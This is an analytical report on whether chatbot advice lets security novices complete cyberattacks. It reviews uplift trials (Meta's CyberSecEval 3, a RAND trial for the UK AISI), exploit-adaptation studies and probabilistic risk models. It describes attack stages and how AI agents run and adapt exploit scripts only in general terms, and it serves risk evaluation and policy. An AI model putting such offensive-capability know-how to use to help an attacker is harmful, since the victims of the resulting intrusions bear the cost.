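# Whether security advice from chatbots helps novices who cannot execute attacks

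## What the question is and what a novice lacks

A person with no background in computer security can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, in ordinary language, how criminals break into company networks and get a clear account within seconds. To carry out a break-in, somebody still has to run the tools, work out why a step failed and adjust the method to the target computer. The question is whether a chatbot's advice lets novices complete attacks they would otherwise have failed to complete, or whether most of them still stop when the practical work begins.

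In this report, a novice is a person without working experience of attacking computer systems, although individual studies draw the line in different places. Advice means answers, explanations or code from a chatbot that the person must then carry out. Execution means carrying it out, including setup, debugging and adapting it to a particular target. An agent is an AI system that runs commands itself, reads the results and decides on the next step. Uplift means how much better people do with AI than with whatever they would otherwise use.

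Sensible people disagree about the answer. In January 2024, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that AI lowers the barrier to entry for novice criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a study of criminals' own forums, where low-skill users found little in AI coding tools that ready-made scripts did not already give them. A free and patient tutor will seem a serious change to someone who thinks attacks are rare because knowledge is rare, but anyone who has watched beginners struggle at a keyboard will expect much less of it, since instructions for common attacks were on the internet long before chatbots. People who disagree may also be thinking of different technologies, because "AI" can mean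 either a chatbot that explains or an agent that acts.

### The steps of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to judge where AI might help attackers. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) uses four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. For a would-be criminal, an attack divides more naturally into six steps: finding a target, getting in, gaining further access, reaching the goal, avoiding detection and making money.

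A chatbot can explain what makes a target weak, such as outdated software or unchanged default settings. Finding those weaknesses requires running scanning tools and reading their output, most of which is irrelevant. A beginner can run the scan as instructed and still not recognize which line matters.

Attackers often get in by deceiving a person. Writing a convincing message is a large part of that work, and a chatbot can do it, so there is little difference between advising on the attack and carrying it out. Breaking in through a software flaw is harder to teach through explanation alone, because an attacker who understands the flaw must still get the attack to work on a specific machine.

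The first computer an attacker breaks into is seldom the one they want. Moving on to others, which specialists call lateral movement, depends on how the particular network is connected and what each account can access. A chatbot can describe the usual methods, but it hasn't seen the network, so the novice has to explore it and report back accurately.

In its January 2024 assessment of AI and the cyber threat, the NCSC forecast how much AI would help less-skilled attackers with each step of an attack. It expected significant uplift, from a low base, in phishing and other deception, moderate uplift in malware and exploits, and none in lateral movement. These were expert judgements about the following two years, which have now passed, not measurements. Still, the forecast uplift was greater for steps that consist mostly of words than for steps that depend on what the attacker finds.

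Reaching the goal is easy to describe. The attacker copies the files, encrypts them or stops the service. Finding the files worth taking in a large, unfamiliar store takes more judgement, although the NCSC expected AI to help attackers of every skill level extract data.

An attacker has to avoid detection during every other step. A chatbot can list what monitoring software looks for, but a mistake produces no error message, so an attacker who sets off an alarm may find out only when they lose access. Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI concentrate on exploiting flaws and pay too little attention to avoiding detection, so there is less evidence about this step than its importance warrants.

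The last step is making money, which is largely a matter of running a business. Hughes and colleagues point out that the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out is a main obstacle to growth for many criminal enterprises. A novice who learns from a chatbot how such trades operate may still have no buyer who trusts them.

Rodriguez and colleagues measure the difficulty of each step of an attack by the time, effort and specialised knowledge it takes, and by how hard it is to repeat across many targets. Advice directly reduces the knowledge an attacker needs to have already. It saves time and effort only for someone who can act on it. An attack needs nearly all of its steps to succeed, so making one step much easier may change the outcome very little.

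### A script that fails

Suppose a novice has found a server running a program with a publicly known flaw. A chatbot has explained the flaw correctly, and the novice has a short program (a script) that exploits it. They run the script and nothing useful happens.

This outcome is common. In *CrossPloit*, Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built working scripts for 97 published flaws in web software, then examined 297 older versions of the same software and confirmed that 149 had the flaw. The scripts worked unchanged on only 22 of these, and the researchers had to adapt them to exploit the other 127. Most often, a component that the script relied on had a different name or place in the older version (58 cases), the input had to change (41), or the script had to reach the flaw by another route (29). Sometimes the surrounding software or the settings differed, and some cases combined several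 of these problems.

The sample is biased towards failure because it consists of versions that the vulnerability databases did not list as affected, so 22 in 149 does not estimate how well scripts work in general. But Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe public scripts as scarce, fragmented and seldom runnable as published. Their two annotators spent about 242 hours getting 97 working scripts out of 217 candidate flaws.

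A script can fail for different reasons that look the same on the novice's screen. The target may not have the flaw, and then the right response is to give up. The target may have the flaw in a form that the script does not fit, and then the script needs to be altered. Or the novice's own setup may be at fault, so that the script never reached the target, and then the novice's computer needs repair. Even the researchers, who had the source code, the official fix and a private copy of the software to experiment on, left 87 of the 297 versions undecided, including 34 that they could not get to run at all.

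A chatbot may well be able to fix a failed script, but it would need the target's exact version and relevant settings, the full error message, the result the script should have produced and a list of what the novice has already changed. A novice is more likely to type only that the script didn't work. To do better, they would have to notice the version number, suspect that it matters and find out settings that a stranger's server may not reveal. Without those facts, the chatbot can offer only a list of plausible repairs, and the novice has no good way to choose among them.

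Some of the repairs will also be wrong. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that contestants in a live hacking competition got flawed reasoning, invented facts and broken code from the AI. It also reports that they trusted the AI less as a result, especially those who knew the field best. This may mean that recognising bad advice takes skill, in which case a novice will follow it for longer.

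In a pilot study, the researchers' successful adaptations took a median of about 17 minutes. The researchers were practiced at guessing why something failed and testing the guess, a skill that a correct explanation of the flaw does not teach.

### Better than what?

A chatbot gives a would-be attacker uplift only if it improves on what the attacker already has, including search engines, forums and tools that other people built. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety rules, which count only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The paper also criticises the developer for never saying how much help is enough to matter. The same rules base their cyberattack threshold on a person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, which is well above a novice's.

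People were attacking computers without understanding them long before chatbots existed. Hackers use the terms "script kiddies" and "skids" for beginners who run programs that more skilled people wrote. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) tracks reported break-ins through three well-known flaws of the 1990s. One was in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers. The person who found the flaw made it public in February 1996, and corrections followed within weeks. Attackers could easily exploit it by hand, yet reported break-ins stayed few until after a script appeared in June. They rose sharply from August and continued until November 1998. The flaw allowed attackers to do far more than fetch a password file, but that was all the script could do, and most of the reported intruders did nothing else. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh took this as a sign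 that the intruders were running the script blindly.

They concluded that automating a flaw, more than disclosing it, sets off widespread intrusions. They based this on three flaws and on reports from victims who chose to come forward. Their definition of "scripting" also includes cookbooks and detailed written instructions, so the history does not cleanly separate advice from code. It does show that many people could break into computers with very little understanding, provided that someone else had done the difficult part and the targets had not been patched.

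To help novices, a chatbot has to improve on the tools and services they can already get. NCSC noted in 2016 that attackers of every skill level often turn first to off-the-shelf tools, and criminals can also rent whole services from one another. When a working tool can be downloaded, an explanation adds little for someone who doesn't want to understand it. A chatbot can help more when the tool fails, because a script kiddie without help could then only give up or try another target.

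### Three kinds of help

AI leaves the most work to the novice when it only explains. The novice learns what a flaw is, which tool people use for it and what an error message means, but still has to carry out the whole attack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial for the research institute RAND. Their paper, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, distinguishes "onboarding" uplift, which gets a beginner started, from "execution" uplift, which helps throughout the attack. Explanation can plausibly give onboarding uplift without much execution uplift.

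In the next kind of help, the chatbot writes a script, and the novice has to put it in the right place, run it and bring back the result. Che, Poveda and colleagues tested this on 38 novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift* and found that those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average than those with only the internet. Experts had checked beforehand that every step was feasible, an assurance real attackers don't have.

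An agent also runs the code. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, the model produces requests to read or write a file, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model in a loop. In the example of the failed script, the agent receives the error message directly, looks up the version, changes the script and tries again. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues gave their 127 adaptation tasks to agents, and the best combination of model and software completed 74. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that script kiddies, who once depended on code from better programmers, can now have an agent write and run it on demand. The person only has to install the agent, point it at something and restart it when it hangs.

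The three kinds of help overlap. Some code editors pass the relevant files to the model automatically, so the user has less to describe but still has to run the program. Reports of real misuse can also mix all three kinds. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported on 832 cases from accounts it had banned. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, but this alone does not show how much they could have done without it. Each trial, forum discussion and criminal case in the following sections therefore needs to be classified by whether the AI served as a source of explanation, a source of code or an agent.

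### Hacking exercises and live targets

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to attack real companies, so most of the experiments use capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), which are legal hacking challenges on systems built for the purpose. The organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in the system. Finding the flag proves that a contestant succeeded, which makes results easy to score and compare.

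A capture-the-flag (CTF) contest also removes much of what makes an attack difficult. Contestants know that a solution exists, so when an attempt fails they know to try something else. They know they have finished when they find the flag. They don't need to avoid detection because, as Sperisen and colleagues stress, the usual CTF has no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. A cyber range, which is a larger simulated network, is more realistic, but many ranges also lack active defenders. Participants in either exercise don't have to turn the result into money.

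In one respect, though, the exercise is harder than crime. A contestant must solve the assigned challenge, while a criminal who does not care who the victim is can try the same method on many systems and break into whichever ones are vulnerable to it. As early as the 1990s, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh recorded scans that searched several million addresses for a single flaw. A novice who fails on nearly every target may still do damage if trying the next one takes almost no effort.

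## A simple model of when advice changes the outcome

Suppose an attack has n steps and needs all of them. Call the attacker's chance of completing the first step p1, the second p2, and so on. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of these chances:

p1 × p2 × … × pn

This example uses invented numbers for an attack with five steps. Three steps depend mainly on knowledge, such as which flaw to look for and which tool exploits it, and a novice has a 0.5 chance of getting each one right. The other two depend on execution, such as making the exploit work on this particular server, and the novice has a 0.1 chance at each. In one case, a chatbot's advice raises the chance at each knowledge step to 0.9 but doesn't change the execution steps. In another, an agent raises the chance at each execution step to 0.8.

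| Help | Each knowledge step | Each execution step | Chance of completing the attack | Successes among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125% | about 12 |
| Advice only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73% | about 73 |
| Execution only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% | 800 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 47% | about 4,670 |

Advice makes completion nearly six times as likely, but more than 99% of novices still fail. Even perfect knowledge would raise their success rate to only 1%, because the two execution steps cap the result. In this example, execution is the binding constraint, the shortage that limits success, so relieving any other shortage changes little. With good execution, advice still makes completion nearly six times as likely, but the increase is from 8% to 47%.

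### Relative and absolute uplift

"Nearly six times as likely" is the relative uplift. The absolute uplift is 0.6 percentage points, or about 60 extra successes among 10,000 people. This absolute figure is the relevant one for whether a chatbot can turn a given beginner into a capable attacker, and it is tiny. A police force handling every successful attack in a country would notice the sixfold rise, and would also care how many people try. If easy advice led ten times as many people to try, 100,000 attempts at 0.73% would produce about 730 successes, up from 12.

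Rates this low are also hard to measure. If the invented numbers were true and researchers gave 100 novices a chatbot and another 100 only a search engine, the chance that nobody in either group finished would be more than 40%. In that case, the trial would show no difference between the groups despite the sixfold effect.

Researchers can get round this by counting the steps that each person completes. In the example, with the knowledge steps first, an unaided novice gets through 0.9 steps on average before failing and an advised one gets through 2.5, but completion is still below 1%. Che and colleagues found a gain of nearly one step for novices with AI-written code, but for the same reason we can't tell from this how many more attacks would succeed.

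### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the separate chances assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the product is exact if each number is the chance of completing a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Those conditional chances are harder to obtain because skill carries over between steps. A person who has just got an exploit working on an unfamiliar server is probably better than average at the next step.

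This can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the 0.1 at each execution step is an average over two kinds of people: one novice in ten can do both steps and the other nine can do neither. The chance of passing both is then 10%, rather than the 1% we get by multiplying the averages. Completion rises from 1.25% without advice to 7.3% with it, both ten times the earlier figures. But if the capable tenth are the hobbyists who already know everything the chatbot would tell them, advice adds nothing for them, and the rest still can't execute the attack. The effect of advice therefore depends on whether the people who lack knowledge are the same people who lack practical skill, which the average for each step does not show.

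Modellers find this difficult to correct. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

The product is also misleading when an attacker has more than one way through a step. A novice who cannot make an exploit work, for example, may be able to buy a stolen password. If a novice has a 0.3 chance of getting in by phishing and a 0.1 chance through a software flaw, and can try both, the overall chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model that represents interchangeable routes with one small number will understate the chance of success.

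### Trying again

So far everyone has had one attempt at each step. If a single attempt succeeds with chance s, and the person makes r attempts, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − s)^r

If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success (s = 0.1), ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. If both execution steps in the example rise to 65% and the knowledge steps are each at 90%, the novice completes the attack about 31% of the time, even though their chance of success on any single attempt hasn't changed.

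Advice can affect both s and r. Suppose a novice working alone gives up after three attempts, which gives a 27% chance of passing the step. A chatbot that always has another suggestion might keep them going for ten attempts, which gives 65%. If it also reads the error messages and proposes sensible repairs, it might double each attempt's chance of success to 0.2, and then ten attempts give 89%. The chatbot can help with persistence and debugging as well as knowledge without ever touching the target, so it is too simple to say that advice improves knowledge steps but not execution steps.

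Retries have limits, though. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If s is 0.1 because one server in ten has the flaw, every attempt on a server without it will fail. Attempts can also alert defenders. If each failure carries a 10% risk of being locked out, the novice's chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 46%, and it stays below 53% however many attempts they make.

Retrying across many targets works the same way. If the chance of success per target is 0.125%, the chance of at least one success across 100 targets is 12%, and if it is 0.73%, the chance rises to 52%. These figures hold only if failures come mostly from the targets, because a novice who has misunderstood the method will repeat the same mistake on all 100.

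### Three views and what they predict

The disagreement over chatbots and novices is largely a disagreement about which of these numbers move.

One view is that execution is the main obstacle for novices. Advice helps with the steps that require knowledge, but the chance of success per attempt, s, stays low, as it did for the novice with the failed script. If so, novices with a chatbot would explain attacks better and start sooner, but get stuck at the same practical steps as other novices. Extra time would help them little. Experienced people would gain more than beginners from the same advice, and replacing the chatbot with an agent would make a much bigger difference than improving the chatbot.

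Others think that advice also teaches execution, because much practical skill consists of reacting sensibly to errors, and a chatbot can coach someone through that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, arguing that an attack's complexity no longer indicates the attacker's skill when AI can supply expertise instantly. But the paper treats assistance and autonomous agents as stages of a single trend, so it does not isolate the effect of advice. If coaching works, the gap between people with and without a chatbot should appear at the practical steps too, and it should widen as they make more attempts. Chatbot users should often paste error messages into their conversations, and those who keep going and can describe what went wrong should gain the most.

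The third view is that neither effect matters much, because ready-made tools already provide the help a novice needs. If a downloaded kit gives a novice a 0.9 chance of success at each knowledge step and 0.8 at each execution step, they succeed 47% of the time without AI, and a chatbot that offers the same levels of help adds nothing. This view predicts little difference between novices with chatbots and novices with a search engine and the usual tools, and little enthusiasm for chatbots among low-skill criminals. Chatbots could still provide uplift where no kit exists or the kit has failed. The view also implies that an experiment will exaggerate uplift if the comparison group can't use ordinary tools.

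A trial that finds no difference between its groups would be consistent with both the first view and the last, so it matters how well both groups did. If nearly everyone failed, inability to execute is the more likely explanation. If nearly everyone succeeded, participants could do the task without AI.

### What published risk models expect

Two groups have tried to work out where in an attack AI should matter, one by looking at costs and the other at probabilities.

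Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
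- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Weaponization, which means preparing the malware or exploit, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took about 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and took 19%. Installation, which means establishing the malware on the victim's system, took only 3%.

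Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to help phishers research victims and write convincing messages. They also expect it to help malware developers produce variants that escape detection, and to help attackers who use SQL injection find vulnerable input fields and automate the exploitation. They worry most that AI will sharply reduce the resources needed for stages that used to require scarce experts.

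We can learn little about novices from these estimates. The experts estimated what the work would cost for a median security specialist at Google, who finds installation routine. A beginner may never get past that phase, so a low cost estimate does not imply a low chance of failure. The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, and few beginners would attempt anything like them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the chain model directly to nine scenarios, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a successful attempt. It estimates the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue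 of attackers' methods, and estimating how likely each step is to work if the previous one did.

Murray and colleagues use the example of a ransomware gang of about ten experienced people attacking small and medium-sized companies without AI. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of getting its malicious code to run, 70% of gaining higher privileges and 65% of spreading through the network. Every step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the whole chain succeeds only 6.4% of the time. With about 200 attempts a year, the gang would still succeed about 13 times. Murray and colleagues put reconnaissance and the gathering of tools at practically 100%, partly because the gang rents its ransomware from a larger group and can use public exploit code. Those two estimates build in the view that ready-made tools leave little for AI to add.

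In the models, most of AI's effect on success across the scenarios comes from five steps: getting in, running malicious code, gaining privileges, spreading through the network and causing the final damage. The effect is uneven, and in some scenarios AI appears to make getting in less likely. In the ransomware example, AI raises the most likely estimate for getting in from 60% to 66% and for running malicious code from 50% to 61%, with wide ranges around both. The AI of late 2025 increased overall risk most in the fraud scenario, where the attacker is an amateur and the closest to a novice. The stated reasons were that AI could write personalised emails and research their recipients, and it increased the number of attacks there as well as their quality.

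All of this is judgement, since nobody observed attackers performing these steps with and without AI. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, including the amateur's fraud, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five kinds of expert, and one human reviewed its answers. Where both sets of estimates exist, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

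Multiplication also magnifies errors in the inputs. Anterola and colleagues used borrowed estimates for a similar ransomware attack and got a completion rate of about 8%. Varying just two of the steps within reasonable ranges gave results between about 5% and about 12%.

The experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers, because the experts disagreed along much the same lines as everyone else. Some thought AI would help less skilled criminals run malicious code, even if it did nothing for more skilled ones. Others answered that an established gang must already have that skill. Some expected AI to take over the hours of trial and error involved in spreading through a network, and others replied that trial and error sets off alarms. Several said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted. The LockBit group, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of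 one bitcoin, a barrier that neither better advice nor better execution removes.

Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled experiments that compare attack success with and without AI, though they note such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible. Jackson and colleagues add that records of real attacks will become less useful as a baseline, because criminals are starting to use AI in ways outsiders cannot easily see. They think estimating uplift may eventually require recruiting people and giving only some of them the AI.

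## Trials in which people attempt attacks with and without a chatbot

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 62 Meta employees volunteered to attempt hacking challenges with and without help from Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Half were experts in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The other half, labelled novices in the study, had technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

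The volunteers worked on Hack The Box, an online service that hosts practice targets. Each person first spent an hour on one challenge, where they could use search engines but not a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to ask Llama for help in a chat window. The researchers counted the phases each person completed: exploring the network, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the machine they had entered.

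With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and were about nine minutes faster on each, while experts completed 6% fewer and were less than two minutes faster on each. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of a challenge, with or without Llama. The phases that novices finished faster wouldn't have taken them much longer without it. Novices reported that Llama reduced their mental effort and made them feel they were learning faster. One experienced volunteer found it good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at naming specific exploits to try.

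The order of the sessions makes these numbers hard to interpret. Everyone worked without Llama first, so anything they learned in the first hour would look like a benefit of the chatbot in the second. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and name two problems that would make Llama look worse. Some second sessions may have run into volunteers' scheduled meetings, adding time pressure. Some volunteers hesitated to interrupt Llama because they wanted the observers to have its complete output. One answer reproduced in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, and repeated waits of that length would use up part of the hour. Starting a randomly chosen half of the volunteers with Llama would have largely cancelled out the effect of practice.

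Meta's novices were also unusual beginners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many real threat actors. Meta's study would understate uplift if its participants already knew the basics that a chatbot would teach a true beginner, and overstate it if they were better at acting on advice.

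Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, but say their design could detect only large effects. The study shows that a 2024 chatbot did not enable technically minded novices to finish a challenge within an hour. It provides much weaker evidence about smaller gains, longer attempts or better models.

### The RAND trial

RAND's trial, by Aguirre and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned it to find out how AI affects attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Their work included three complete attack chains of differing difficulty.

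The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to have access to AI and the rest to control groups without it. The two halves should therefore have differed only by chance in skill and motivation. Nobody's attempt with AI benefited from an earlier attempt without it. The researchers also sorted participants into skill tiers to compare novices with novices and technical people with technical people. Some people in the technical tier had a background in cybersecurity.

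The AI models included o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges. The trial therefore tested the models' advice, and participants had much more time than Meta's volunteers to learn, make mistakes and try again.

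A control group without AI is hard to arrange. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and found that the spread of AI into everyday tools makes it difficult to define a suitable control group and to keep AI out of it. A trial will understate uplift if some people in the control group use a chatbot, and will overstate it if the group lacks a search engine and the usual tools.

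Almost nobody in the trial completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates of how much AI helped people complete whole chains as generally not statistically significant.

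Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They also compare only the people who finished, so some of the benefit of random assignment is lost. For example, if a chatbot helps slower novices finish within the time limit, they lower the AI group's average speed, while similar people in the control group aren't counted. The true speedup for novices could then be larger than 2.2 times. It could also be smaller, because an average over a few successful people depends heavily on who they are.

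### Why an 18-point difference can fail the test

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Even an 18-point difference can easily fail this test with groups of this size.

Suppose that half of the participants, 78 people, were novices, and that 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. If 15 novices with AI (38.5%) and eight without it (20.5%) finished the easiest chain, the difference would be 18 percentage points, as the trial found. These group sizes and completion rates are invented.

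Another trial with different people would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much the difference typically varies for this reason:

√( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

Here p1 and p2 are the proportions who finished in each group, and n1 and n2 are the sizes of the groups. With the invented numbers this is

√( 0.205 × 0.795/39 + 0.385 × 0.615/39 ) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In this case it runs from about −2 to +38 points. Because it includes zero, the difference is not significant. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the interval would have just excluded zero.

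The interval also includes very large effects, and at its upper end AI nearly triples the completion rate. The result would therefore not establish either that chatbots help novices or that they don't, and the best single estimate would still be 18 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to focus on effect sizes and confidence intervals instead of classifying results as significant or not.

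The table below shows how group size affects a trial's statistical power (last column), which is the chance that it will find a significant difference if the effect is real. It assumes that 20% of novices finish without AI and 38% with it.

| Novices in each group | 95% interval around an 18-point difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 to +46 points | 25% |
| 39 | −2 to +38 points | 43% |
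| 100 | +6 to +30 points | 82% |
| 200 | +9 to +27 points | 98% |

With 39 novices in each group, a trial would miss a real effect of 18 percentage points more than half the time. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), which would take nearly 100 novices in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. A trial would need about 165 novices in each group to have 80% power at that threshold.

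If each of those 330 people had eight hours, the trial would take more than 2,600 hours of their time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that uplift experiments need large samples but are often so long that researchers have to settle for small ones. RAND's trial was not small for the field. The median sample in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 people.

Counting completed steps can reveal a gain that completion rates miss. In one biology laboratory trial, for example, novices with AI got further but did not finish much more often. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of aiming for statistical power. Recording where novices got stuck, what they asked and what they did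 with the answer can show how a chatbot helps, even when a study has too few participants to measure how much it helps.

The 18-point difference still calls for some caution, because a trial that makes many comparisons will produce some large differences by luck. Two skill tiers and three chains already give six comparisons of completion. If AI had no effect on any of them and they were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The risk was lower in RAND's trial, because too few people finished the harder chains for chance to produce a big difference there. But people notice the largest estimate first, and in a small trial that estimate tends to be too high.

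For the harder chains, the low completion rate is more informative than the comparison between groups, because any increase from AI can be no larger than the completion rate among people who had it. If none of 39 novices with a chatbot had finished a harder chain, for example, we could be 95% confident that the true completion rate for such people was below about 7%. An effect that small could still matter across a large population, but the result would rule out the possibility that the chatbots of 2025 made most novices capable of completing these attacks. An agent running newer models later solved all of the challenges.

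### Whether novices gain more than skilled people

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger estimates for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps weaker performers most, narrowing the gap with stronger ones. They call the evidence limited, and a rough calculation supports that description. The estimates for the two tiers differ by 13 points, but if the technical groups were about the same size as the invented novice groups, the 95% interval around that difference would run from roughly −15 to +41.

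Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. Someone who can already complete the easiest chain without a chatbot cannot improve on that result with one, so a small gain on an easy task does not mean that AI has little to offer skilled people. Their gains would normally be easier to see on the harder chains, but hardly anyone finished those.

Meta's results point the same way as RAND's, with a gain for novices and a slight loss for experts, though neither difference was significant. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a Hack The Box contest with a similar pattern. About 73% of 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Teams chose whether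 to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The agents could also act, so the contest is weak evidence about advice.

Even if novices gain more from a chatbot, they do not necessarily become more dangerous than skilled people who use the same one. A novice who improves from 20% to 38% on an easy attack chain may still be well behind a technical person who gained only 5 percentage points.

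### Getting started and getting finished

Novices in the RAND trial gained most on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped people get started more than it helped them execute attacks, by giving them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Help with onboarding alone could explain the results for completion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of getting started from 40% to 76% but makes no difference after that. If half of those who start the easiest chain finish it, completion rises from 20% to 38%. If only 2% of those who start a harder chain finish it, completion rises from 0.8% to 1.5%, and almost nobody in either group would finish in a trial of this size. AI can therefore produce a large gain on an easy chain without helping with execution at all.

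A chatbot that did help with execution could produce the same pattern. Suppose people must answer each question correctly before moving on to the next, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 40% to 50%. The proportion of people still going is then 10 points higher with AI after the first question, 9 points higher after the second, 6 after the third and 4 after the fourth. The gap shrinks because fewer people remain in either group, so a reader could easily conclude that AI helps mostly at the beginning, even though it helps equally on every question.

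Researchers could avoid this by looking at each question only among the people who reached it, but then the groups would no longer be comparable. Suppose that 30 of every 100 novices can answer the first question unaided, and that another 40 can answer it only with a chatbot. Without AI, 15 of the 30 finish the chain. With AI, 18 of those 30 finish, as do 8 of the other 40. The completion rate among those who passed the first question falls from 50% to 37% because that group now includes weaker novices. AI would therefore appear to hinder execution, even though it helped more novices of both kinds finish.

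The questions themselves may also explain part of the pattern. If the opening questions were the easiest, chatbots may help most with easy questions, wherever they come in an attack. Later questions also depend more on what the participant has already found. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the study of a live hacking contest, points to poor prompting and missing context as the contestants' main bottleneck in working with AI. A chatbot that could help with execution might therefore fail to do so because the novice, like the one with the failed script, doesn't tell it enough.

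A better test would start some participants partway through an attack chain, with the earlier steps already done, and give a random half of them a chatbot. They would all then face the execution steps, including people who would never have reached them unaided. This design would suit Aguirre and colleagues' recommendation that future studies concentrate on the bottleneck tasks where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

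Onboarding still seems the likelier explanation for most of the gain from the chatbots in this trial. It fits Meta's finding that the phases novices completed faster were the ones they would have completed fairly soon anyway, and the experienced volunteer's complaint about specific exploits. Participants also had eight hours on the harder chains, where good help with execution could have made a difference, and nearly everyone failed. This is evidence against a large execution uplift, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

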